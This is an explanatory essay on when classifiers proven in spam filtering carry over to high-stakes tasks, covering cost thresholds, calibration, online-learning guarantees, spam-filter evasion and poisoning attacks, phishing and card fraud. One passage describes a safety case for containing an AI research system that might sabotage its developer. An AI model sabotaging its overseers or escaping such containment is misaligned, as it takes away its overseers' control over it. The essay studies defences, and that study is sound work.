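# When do statistical classifiers transfer from low-stakes adversarial settings to high-stakes tasks?

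## Classifiers, the cost of their errors, and what makes a task high-stakes

A statistical classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to score inputs, then sorts each input into a class by its score. Email providers use classifiers to separate junk mail from real mail, banks use them to stop payments on stolen cards, and hospitals use them to warn staff about patients who are getting worse. AI companies use them to catch messages that ask chatbots for help with weapons or break-ins. Many of these settings have an adversary, someone who changes inputs to get them misclassified, such as a spammer who rewords an advertisement until it reaches the inbox.

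Spam filtering is the best-known success of statistical classifiers. Senders have tried to get past the filters for decades, yet the filters work well enough that most people with an email account forget they exist. This success may not carry over to a task like guarding against a disaster. The statistics are the same in both settings, but the settings differ in ways that lie mostly outside the classifier, namely how much harm an error does and how soon anyone finds out about it.

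### Scores, thresholds and errors

A message filter might give each message a score between 0 and 1 and flag those that score above a threshold. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless input that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful input that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually harmful, and it depends on both the classifier and the base rate. A classifier that is right about nearly everything it flags in a stream full of spam can be wrong about most of what it flags when harmful inputs are rare.

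Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to whether a classifier is worth having. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues), an early test of learned spam filters, used a collection of 2,893 messages, of which 16.6% were spam. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 83.4% accurate. Accuracy also treats blocking a job offer and letting through an advertisement as equally bad, which no user would accept. The remedy is to weight each error by the harm it does and use those weights to choose the threshold for flagging a message.

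### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose that the score p is the true probability that an input is harmful. Write c_FN for the cost of a miss and c_FP for the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the input through does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of letting it through is p × c_FN. Flagging it does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × c_FP. The cheaper choice is to flag whenever

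p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the unit can be dollars or minutes.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general form of this rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to treat an input as harmful even when it is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by annoying the customer if it refuses a legitimate one. It loses the whole x by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of x by approving a legitimate one. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once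 it passes about 4%. At the 4% threshold, about 96 of every 100 customers turned away would be honest. The rule is now routine enough that scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, includes a tool for tuning thresholds to costs and demonstrates it on a problem from Elkan's paper.

For spam, by contrast, a false positive is usually worse than a false negative. If losing a real message is nine times worse than seeing a spam message, then c_FP is 9, c_FN is 1, and the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The filter should remove a message only if it is at least 90% likely to be spam.

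The figure of nine is a judgement based on what happens to flagged mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed it for a system that returns a blocked message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, which is a nuisance but loses nothing. If the system deletes blocked mail, the loss is permanent. For that case they followed a 1998 experiment by Mehran Sahami and colleagues. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* reports that the experiment treated blocking one real message as equal in harm to letting through 999 spam messages, which raises the threshold to 0.999.

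The same program, tested on the same messages, was a clear success or a failure depending on whether a person could undo its errors. Androutsopoulos and colleagues divided the cost of having no filter by the cost of having one, so a score below 1 meant that users would be better off without it. When errors could be undone, blocking a real message counted as nine times as bad as letting a spam message through, and their best version scored 3.94. When blocked mail was deleted, the ratio was 999 and the basic version scored 0.23, although 99.43% of what it flagged was spam. It blocked only about two of the 2,412 real messages, but at 999 units each, those errors added nearly 2,000 units of cost, while letting all 481 spam messages through would have added only 481. One version blocked no real messages and scored 2.86, but only with one particular vocabulary size, which the researchers doubted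 anyone could pick in advance. They judged the filter "not safe enough to use" for deleting mail.

### When the threshold is one in a million

If a miss is about a million times worse than a false alarm, as someone might judge for a filter meant to stop a mass poisoning, the threshold becomes 1 / 1,000,001, or about 0.000001. A classifier that follows the rule will then flag an input that is 99.999% likely to be harmless.

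With a threshold this low, a classifier needs strong evidence to let an input through, whereas a spam filter needs strong evidence to block a message. Suppose one input in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that had learned nothing about the content of the inputs would give each of them a score of 0.0001, which is a hundred times the threshold, so it would flag everything. To let an input through, it would need evidence that cuts the probability of harm a hundredfold.

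The derivation also assumed that p is a true probability, but scores seldom are. A classifier is calibrated when its scores are true probabilities, so that 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are harmful. According to *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (2024), no calibration method achieves this perfectly, partly because data are always finite. Naive Bayes, the simple method behind the early spam filters, is poorly calibrated. It treats each word as independent evidence, and Elkan notes that its probabilities are usually too extreme, close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank inputs in the right order. He advises ignoring the theoretical threshold for such a classifier and finding the lowest-cost threshold by experiment.

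That advice works where experiments are easy to run and both kinds of error are common, but it does not help much when the threshold is near 0.000001. An error of 0.01 in a score hardly matters when the threshold is 0.9, but it is ten thousand times as large as a threshold of 0.000001. Checking a score that low directly would take about a million labelled inputs for each harmful one found.

Small probabilities can be estimated without waiting for the event to happen. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several ways of doing this on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. They estimated the probability that an input drawn at random from a specified source would make the model produce a particular word or fragment, in cases where the true probability was between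 one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Plain sampling does not work in that range. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activity avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million.

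The new method often did better under a roughly symmetric penalty, but when the penalty for underestimates was much heavier, the method that overestimates could do better because its bias worked as a safety margin. So the unequal error costs that lower the threshold to one in a million also affect how one should estimate the probabilities to compare with it. These results come from very small models, and the researchers knew the source of the inputs. An adversary does not draw inputs at random from a known source, so the work is better evidence that the problem is hard than that anyone has solved it for a classifier under attack.

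Even a well-calibrated score is reliable only for the mix of inputs it was calibrated on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. The mildest form is a change in the base rate alone, and Elkan proved a formula that corrects for it. Suppose that a filter trained on mail that is half spam gives a message a score of 0.9. In a mailbox where only 10% of the mail is spam, the correct probability is 0.5, and a filter with its threshold at 0.9 should now let the message through. The formula assumes that the proportions of spam and real mail have changed but that each still looks the way it did in training. Adversaries deliberately try to make that assumption false.

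### What makes a task low-stakes

The cost rule deals with one input at a time. Whether a classifier is good enough for a task depends on how it performs over a long run of decisions, during which the inputs change and the operators retrain it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend), called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance over a long period counts. A task is high-stakes if one or a few errors can do serious or irreversible harm.

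A low-stakes task can still be expensive in total. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spam filtering is still low-stakes in Christiano's sense because the total consists of an enormous number of small losses, none of which would ruin anyone.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates his formal version, which uses three quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is a limit on the harm that any one decision can do, compared with the best decision available. The second, k, is the latency, or how many decisions the system makes before retraining catches up with what has happened. The total number of decisions is T. The low-stakes goal is to keep the system's total loss within O(ρk√T) of an ideal system's, where O means "up to a constant factor".

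Because the permitted excess loss grows with the square root of the number of messages, a spam filter that handles a hundred times as many messages is allowed only ten times the excess loss, so the excess per message falls to a tenth. As an illustration that ignores the constant, suppose a wrong decision causes at most 5 seconds of annoyance and the filter makes 10 decisions before it catches up. Then ρ is 5 seconds, k is 10 and ρk is 50 seconds.

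| Messages handled (T) | Limit on total excess annoyance (ρk√T) | Limit per message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 5,000 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

After a million messages, the filter averages at most a twentieth of a second per message worse than the ideal. It may have made many mistakes, especially early on or after spammers changed their methods, but they have little effect on the average over that many messages.

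In the first row of the table, the bound after 100 messages is 5 seconds per message. That is the worst a message can do anyway, so the bound is uninformative up to that point. In general, it is uninformative until T exceeds k². When k is 10, that takes 100 messages, which a busy mail server handles almost immediately. But if the classifier makes 10,000 more decisions before the operators learn whether one was right, k is 10,000 and the threshold is 100 million decisions. Slow feedback alone can therefore make the guarantee useless in practice, even where each error is trivial.

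A large ρ causes a worse problem, because once ρk is comparable to everything at stake, a classifier can satisfy the bound and still permit a disaster. For example, if a classifier guards a chemical plant worth $1 billion and a single miss can destroy the plant, then ρ is $1 billion. With k at 10, ρk is ten times the value of the plant, and over 10,000 decisions the bound permits an excess loss of $1 trillion. The limit per decision still shrinks as T grows, but the average becomes good only over a long run of decisions, and the plant may be destroyed before then.

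### Where the guarantee comes from

The square root comes from online learning, the theory of programs that learn while making decisions. The field's central measure is regret, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, defines as the decision-maker's total cost minus the total cost of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. For a spam filter, that choice is the one setting that would have done best over the whole stream of mail.

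The simplest method that keeps regret low is online gradient descent. After each decision, the program calculates which small change to its settings would have reduced the loss on that decision, and takes a step in that direction. The steps get shorter over time. A theorem in the *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning shows that the regret after T decisions is at most 3GD√T, where D is the width of the range of allowed settings and G limits how steeply the loss can change as the settings change. The product GD limits how much one decision can matter, so it plays the role of ρ.

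The theorem holds for every sequence of losses, including one that an opponent chooses to do damage. The textbook uses spam filtering as an example because a filter has to cope with data that adversaries generate. A spammer can raise the filter's losses but cannot push its regret past the bound. However, regret only compares the filter with the best single setting. If spammers change their methods so much that no single setting does well over the whole period, a filter can have low regret and still let through a lot of spam.

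The guarantee also requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, so that steps downhill lead towards the best setting instead of getting stuck in a higher hollow. Simple spam filters can meet this condition, but neural networks, which are now used for much of classification, do not. Christiano acknowledged this gap and argued, without proving it, that a similar result was reasonable to expect in practice.

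The program can correct itself only if someone tells it which decisions were wrong. Users do this for spam when they press the "junk" button or rescue a message from the junk folder, though, as the textbook's example allows, the system may know the right labels for all of the mail, some of it or none. Late feedback is better than none, but the delay does more harm when there is an opponent. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the data and only adds to it when the data are random. The penalty is somewhat milder than Christiano's formula implies. For a delay of fixed length, the results they review and extend make regret grow with the square root of the delay, whereas in his formula it grows with the delay, k. Using the square root would reduce the half-second in the table to about 0.16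 seconds. Christiano's formula is more cautious, and the milder penalty doesn't help in the case of the chemical plant.

The last assumption is that the feedback is correct. Buhl and colleagues add a second term to the bound, ρε′T, for the error rate ε′ that retraining never removes because the training signal misses those errors. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so its average per decision does not fall with experience. For the spam filter, a remaining error rate of 1% adds at most 0.05 seconds per message, too little for anyone to notice. If each wrong decision can kill someone, the same rate over a million decisions allows up to 10,000 deaths.

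Christiano wrote the definition for AI alignment. He wanted to separate the problem of giving an AI system a good objective from the problem of preventing rare catastrophes, which does not arise when stakes are low. Applying the definition to classifiers is a natural extension, because the mathematics comes from a field that already treated spam filtering as a standard problem.

People can partly choose how high the stakes are, which is easier to see in alignment than in spam filtering. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument allows for some errors by the system. They place it in a data centre with no outside connection, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, check the paper it sends out, and then reset the data centre, so that real damage would take many bad actions in a single run. This setup is meant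 to keep ρ small by construction. Returning blocked mail to its sender instead of deleting it did the same for the early spam filter. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails when stakes are high, because a few errors are then enough for disaster, and retraining, which comes after the harm, can no longer keep the error rate in check.

### Four conditions

How much of the spam filter's record carries over to another task depends, then, on four conditions.

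An adaptive adversary changes inputs in response to the classifier in use. The danger grows with the number of attempts the adversary can make and how much they learn from each.

A classifier's decision threshold depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. Whether its average performance is worth measuring depends on how much harm the worst single error could do.

The data can also shift, with or without an adversary. Retraining can adapt a classifier to the shift if correct labels arrive before serious harm occurs, but the delay between a decision and its label is often longer outside email.

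The remaining condition is an input-space constraint, a limit on the inputs that will still achieve the adversary's purpose. For example, a spammer trying to evade a filter can misspell a product's name only so far before customers can't read it.

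## Spam filtering

Most programmers who try to stop spam begin by writing rules. Paul Graham spent about six months on them. A rule that flagged every message containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and blocked only 1.2% of his real mail. The last few percent of the spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more real mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported better results from a program that counted words and calculated how strongly each one indicated spam. This method, called naive Bayes, is simple enough to work through by hand.

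### From word counts to odds

Suppose that a word appears in 20% of spam messages and 0.1% of real ones. It is 200 times as common in spam, so finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by 200. A word that is twice as common in real mail multiplies the odds by one half. Naive Bayes takes the odds that applied before anyone read the message and multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

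odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

If spam and real mail are equally common, the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. One word that multiplies the odds by 200 and another that multiplies them by 5 raise them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Adding ten innocent words that each halve the odds divides them by 1,024, which leaves them at about 0.98 to 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would then let the message through, as it would with only seven of those innocent words.

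The method is called naive because it treats words as independent evidence even when, like "money" and "back", they tend to arrive together.

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 real ones. His program split each message into words, including those in the headers, which record the sender and route. It counted how often each word occurred in each collection, doubling the counts from real mail to make false positives less likely. From these counts, it estimated the probability that a message containing a given word was spam, and it kept each estimate between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message, it combined only the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5 and flagged the message if the result was above 0.9. Graham assumed that a new message was equally likely to be spam or real, because the share of spam in his mail changed too much from hour to hour to be useful.

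One of his examples shows how far ordinary words can move a score. The words "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of 0.99, and those three alone would have put the odds of spam at about 970,000 to 1. The message also contained four weaker signs of spam and eight words more typical of his real mail, such as "shortest" and "sorry", which the sender probably had not included to evade the filter. Those eight words brought the final probability down to 0.9027, barely over the threshold.

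In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) traced statistical spam filtering to two papers from the same 1998 conference, one by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin and the other by Sahami's group at Microsoft Research. Pantel and Lin's filter was the better of the two, but it caught only 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of real mail, while Graham's caught 99.5% and blocked less than 0.03%. Graham thought the biggest reason for the difference was that Pantel and Lin ignored the headers. They also trained on only 626 messages, and their filter used every word in a message, so a spammer could have outweighed the incriminating words by adding a large block of random text.

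In one month of use, an improved version of Graham's filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. By then he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 real messages, or 0.06%, but he did not trust this rate because the sample was so small. The results also came only from his own mail. Graham wrote about programming languages, and no spammer had yet sent him a message containing the word "Lisp", so a message with that word was almost certain to pass the filter. He noted in 2003 that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters.

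### A game with costs on both sides

A spammer can add ten innocent words to an advertisement with very little effort. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains a fixed amount when a message gets through and incurs a loss for each change he makes to it. He looks for the changes that will get the message past the filter with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the message is worth to him. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and loses much more by blocking real mail than by missing spam.

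They tested the model on the 2,893 messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. Getting a message through was worth 20 units to the spammer and adding or replacing a word cost 1, so he could afford about twenty words. In another version he paid by the character and could add 200 of them. These are the results when blocking a real message cost ten times as much as missing a spam message:

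| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter: spam missed (of 481) | Ordinary filter: real mail blocked (of 2,412) | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed | Adversary-aware filter: real mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding words, paid for by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swapping words for synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

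Adding twenty words reduced the share of spam that the ordinary filter caught from about 80% to zero. Standard testing does not reveal this weakness. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that such testing is based on the assumption that the data in use will resemble the data collected during design, and an adaptive adversary makes that assumption false. They recommend simulating attacks before deployment.

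For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter calculates which spam messages a spammer would have turned into it with the least effort, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. It also blocked less legitimate mail than the ordinary filter. A sensible spammer rarely sends spam unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be a legitimate one that uses the same words.

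The filter's success depended on having the spammer's exact costs and gains. The spammer, in turn, knew the filter's word scores but assumed that it made no allowance for his attacks. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, called the assumption of complete knowledge unrealistic for security work. They proposed giving the filter a range of possible costs and gains for the adversary, simulating the best attack for each, and using the results to estimate how likely each disguise is.

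Even with full knowledge, the filter missed 164 messages when the spammer used synonyms. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, retraining the filter after each, its performance swung back and forth between two levels. The spammer added words typical of real mail, and retraining turned those words into signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and after another round of retraining they looked innocent again and were worth adding. The adversary-aware filter still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round. Spam filtering can work this way for years without either side winning.

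### Learning about a filter by testing it

A real spammer doesn't know the filter's word scores, but he can open an account behind the filter, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how much he could learn this way in *Adversarial Learning*. Their results cover linear filters, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is a linear filter because multiplying its word ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

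The attacker needs the spam message he wants to send and one ordinary message that gets through the filter. He treats the ordinary message as a heavily altered copy of his spam and tries to undo the alterations one by one, keeping each reversal if the result still gets through. When no single reversal works, he tries replacing two alterations with one. Lowd and Meek proved that when neither kind of change works any more, his message has at most twice the minimum number of altered words needed to get through. The number of test messages grows polynomially with the number of words the filter uses, while trying every combination would take exponentially many.

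A spammer doesn't have to understand a filter to get past it, since a good disguise for a message is easier to find than a full description of the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

They then tried the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words needed a median of 261,000 test messages and altered 23 words. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed about 25,000 test messages and altered 34 words. The other filter, which used maximum entropy, was easier to beat, with medians of 9,000 to 119,000 test messages and 10 to 12 altered words. These medians exclude runs in which the attack could not start because the attacker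 found no word that changed the verdict, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

Lowd and Meek considered these numbers reasonably efficient, and expected that an attacker who knew more about email could succeed with far fewer messages. But an email provider would probably notice 25,000 near-identical messages to one account. The filter may also change before the attacker has finished, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the old filter would help against the new one. Graham had proposed training a separate filter for each user, so that a spammer who found a message that passed the filter on his own test account would learn little about other users' filters.

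The experiment also treated every word change as equally hard for the spammer, which overstates the filter's robustness. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that a spammer can write "cash" for "money", or "claerance" for "clearance", with almost no harm to the message. Evasion became much easier once they allowed for such substitutions. Designers often trim a filter's vocabulary to the most informative words, which makes evasion easier still because the substitutes are then likely to lie outside the vocabulary. One of Li and Vorobeychik's remedies was to group interchangeable words and count each group as a single word. They were sceptical of relying on retraining alone, since spammers adapt quickly and labelling many new messages is expensive.

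### Corrupting the training mail

Retraining also lets an adversary corrupt the filter. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads whose scoring method grew out of Graham's. The attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks these messages as spam, the filter retrains, and all of those words become evidence of spam. The filter then starts to classify real mail that uses them as spam or "unsure", which keeps it out of the inbox.

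An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages, about 100 in 10,000, could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A word list from public discussion groups worked best because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training mail.

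The labels in this attack are all correct. The guarantee for low-stakes tasks assumes accurate feedback, but accurate feedback doesn't protect a filter if the adversary can choose which examples it learns from.

A second version of the attack targets a single message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000 changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

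One of the two defences tested was to train small test filters with and without each new message, and discard the message if it made the filter noticeably worse at recognising real mail. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-style attack message and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the messages aimed at a single bid, because they harm the filtering of a message that has not yet arrived, and that harm may not show up in tests on existing mail.

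The other defence resets the thresholds after each round of training, on the theory that the attack raises all scores but keeps their order. With this defence, real mail no longer went into the spam folder, and the filter labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled almost all of the spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled 1% of the mail, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

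### Why filters still hold up

These attacks all work in experiments, yet most inboxes remain usable, largely because filters make spam less profitable. Graham estimated in 2002 that at best 15 people in a million replied to a spam message, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue. Sending a million messages cost about $200 at the cheapest rate, so each reply cost the spammer about $13. A filter that stops 95% of the messages raises this twentyfold, to about $267, and one that stops 99.9% raises it to about $13,000, which few products sold by spam could cover.

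These are one programmer's rough estimates, and the calculation assumes that people who still receive the spam reply as often as before. Rao and Reiley later studied the economics of spam and also found that it earns little. They estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, roughly a hundredth of what they estimated spam costs American firms and consumers. Spammers earn so little per message that they cannot spend much on each one. A filter can therefore work even if spammers are able to evade it, as long as evading it costs them more than the extra replies bring in.

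Disguising a message also reduces the number of replies it gets. Graham predicted that spammers would eventually have to send a line or two of neutral text followed by a link, because filters would catch anything more enthusiastic. One of the four messages that got past his filter in his test month was of this kind, from someone who claimed to have finished a homepage and wanted him to look at it. He expected such messages to attract few replies, since otherwise every spammer would already be sending them. In the terms of Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer stops altering a message once it no longer helps to sell the product.

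This limit is looser than it first appears, because people can read text that a filter can't. *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (Amadeo, 2023) describes messages built from look-alike characters, such as a mathematical symbol that resembles a bold "C" or a zero in place of an "O". A person can read "Congratulations" written this way with little trouble, but a filter that works from the character codes treats it as a new string. Listing every possible misspelling is impractical. Amadeo recalls that such messages regularly reached his Gmail inbox in the first half of 2023 and then largely stopped.

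He credits the change to RETVec, a text encoder that Google had added to Gmail's spam filter. An encoder turns words into numbers for the classifier to score. RETVec gives similar numbers to words that look alike, so a disguised word ends up close to the original. This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's grouping of interchangeable words, but it needs no list of substitutes. *RETVec* (2023), the paper that introduced the encoder, reports 10–15% more resilience to typos and deliberate attacks than popular alternatives. An improvement of that size makes disguising words less useful but doesn't stop it from working.

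Filters also get a steady supply of new labels from users who click the junk button, usually within hours or days of an error. Spammers can find a new trick, but they have to use it on many people to make money, and some of those people report it, which gives the filter the examples it needs to catch the trick.

Finally, spam filters are stronger because they use evidence other than a message's wording. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists some of the signals Gmail uses, including the sender's internet address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail, and what users have done with the sender's earlier messages. Authentication lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail and a key for checking its signatures, so a receiving server can detect many forgeries. Adding innocent words to a message does not improve the reputation of the computer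 that sent it. A spammer would have to keep paying for new domains and servers or take over someone else's. Even in 2003, one of the spam messages that Graham's filter missed had been sent through a badly secured form on an innocent website.

The attacks by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek changed only the words of a message, so their results are good evidence about classifiers that use only text, but weaker evidence about a modern email service.

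### Gmail's record

The most-quoted performance figures come from Google's Gmail, which had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024. Somanchi (2015), a Gmail product manager, wrote that less than 0.1% of the mail in the average inbox was spam and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. Kumaran later wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. These are the company's own figures, and the posts do not explain how Google measured them.

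The share of an inbox that is spam depends on how much spam was sent as well as what fraction the filter missed. Suppose a user's inbox holds about 1,000 real messages and one spam message, making it about 0.1% spam. If spammers sent that user 1,000 messages, the filter missed 0.1% of them, but if they sent ten, it missed 10%. Gmail's 99.9% figure avoids this problem because it measures the share of harmful mail that was blocked. However, if it counts individual messages, a million blocked copies of one crude advertisement count as a million successes, so the figure is little evidence of how Gmail handles a rare and carefully written message.

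At that rate of misfiled mail, a user who gets 10,000 wanted messages in a year would lose at most five to the spam folder, and could still find them there. If 2.5 billion users each received ten wanted messages a day, the same rate would allow up to 12.5 million misfiled messages daily. Gmail can tolerate that because each user is affected by only a few errors and can usually reverse them.

Google has kept replacing parts of Gmail's spam filter. Google (2023) stated that RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the filter's use of Google's specialised processors by 83%. A filter that already stops nearly all spam cannot stop 38% more of it, so the 38% presumably refers to something narrower than all incoming spam. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* gives a clearer figure: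 missed spam fell by nearly 18%, a useful improvement that still leaves more than four-fifths of the misses.

A year later, Google added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malicious software. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits it with blocking 20% more spam and reviewing 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. The increase in reviewing may matter more, because it shortens the delay between a user's report and the filter's response. Wen also reports that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Wen still expected a second wave as attackers adjusted, the same back-and-forth that Dalvi and colleagues saw in their simulation twenty years before.

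People disagree about what counts as an error. Kumaran wrote partly to answer questions about how Gmail classifies bulk mail from organisations, including retailers, charities and political groups of all leanings. A campaign whose fundraising appeals land in the spam folder regards them as false positives, while a recipient who never asked for them may think the filter was right. Graham proposed defining spam as unsolicited automated email, which would include political mailings and much of the marketing that companies send to past customers, though legal definitions often exempt such marketing. Two of Graham's own false positives were newsletters he had never asked for, and he counted them as errors only because he hadn't been marking them as spam.

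Gmail's filter learns from which messages users report as spam and which they mark as not spam, and it can treat the same newsletter differently for different users. This suits users, but it means the labels record their preferences as well as facts about the mail. If some of a sender's readers are quick to report spam, its messages are more likely to be filtered even if many other readers want them. Google offers bulk senders data on spam reports and delivery errors to help them diagnose problems.

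### When one message is enough

Most of the filter's advantages depend on the spammer needing to send many messages. Someone who sends a forged invoice to one company's finance department does not need to. If a single payment would bring in $1 million, spending weeks on one message can be worthwhile for the attacker, as it would not be for a seller of cheap pills.

Phishing, which uses a deceptive message to obtain money or passwords, is also less constrained in its wording. An advertisement eventually has to read like one, but a fraudulent request to pay an invoice can use the same words as a real one, so the attacker doesn't need Li and Vorobeychik's synonyms or Amadeo's odd characters. If the attacker has broken into a supplier's email account, the message also comes from a genuine address with a good reputation, and it passes authentication because the supplier's server sent it.

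User reports also help less when a message goes to only one person, because there are no earlier recipients to complain and the victim may not realise what has happened until the money is gone. Nelson and colleagues' first defence had the same weakness in a different setting. It caught attacks that damaged mail in general but missed those aimed at one future message.

Even the 99.9% catch rate gives limited protection against phishing, because an attacker may need only one message in a thousand to get through, far fewer than an advertiser needs. Suppose that rate held for carefully written phishing messages, which is a generous assumption, and an attacker sent a different one to each of 1,000 employees. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance that at least one message got through would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Someone would still have to fall for it, and the company might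 have other safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment.

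## Payment-card fraud

A spammer has to send many messages to make money, but a thief with a stolen card number can profit from a single payment. Banks fight card fraud with classifiers trained on past payments. An error costs more than a misfiled email, yet over the past decade British banks have kept card losses roughly level while the number of frauds doubled. These figures for UK-issued cards come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), published by the banking industry's trade body:

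| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
| Attempted fraud stopped | £986.0 million | £1,333.3 million |
| Cases with a loss | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |
| Loss per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Classifiers are only partly responsible for this improvement. The spread of chip cards helped cut counterfeit-card losses from £36.9 million to £4.7 million over the same period, and online shoppers now face more identity checks. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts card fraud in the European Economic Area (the European Union and three neighbouring countries) at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of card payments.

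The headline figures in both reports count fraud and losses but omit honest payments that banks refused. Both are needed to judge a bank's fraud detection, since a bank could eliminate card fraud by refusing every payment.

### From payment to investigation

A card payment has to be approved or refused while the customer waits. Depending on the system, a score can lead to approval, refusal or an extra identity check, and investigators later look into the most suspicious payments.

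In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system their industrial partner used every day. The terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance, which takes a few milliseconds for an online payment. Hand-written rules then block payments that look clearly fraudulent. These rules must be fast and raise very few false alarms, so they use only the few facts available when the payment is requested.

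Once a payment has gone through, the system compares it with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of earlier purchases. A classifier and a second set of rules score it, and the highest-scoring payments go to investigators, who phone the cardholder and block the card if the payment was fraudulent. The classifier cannot stop the first fraudulent payment, but it can limit how much the thief takes afterwards.

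In Elkan's example of the $100 and $1,000 payments, the bank used the probability of fraud earlier, to decide whether to approve a payment. European banks can also use a risk score to skip a customer's identity check when the risk is low. Such exemptions are common for online and other remote card payments (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk*, 2025).

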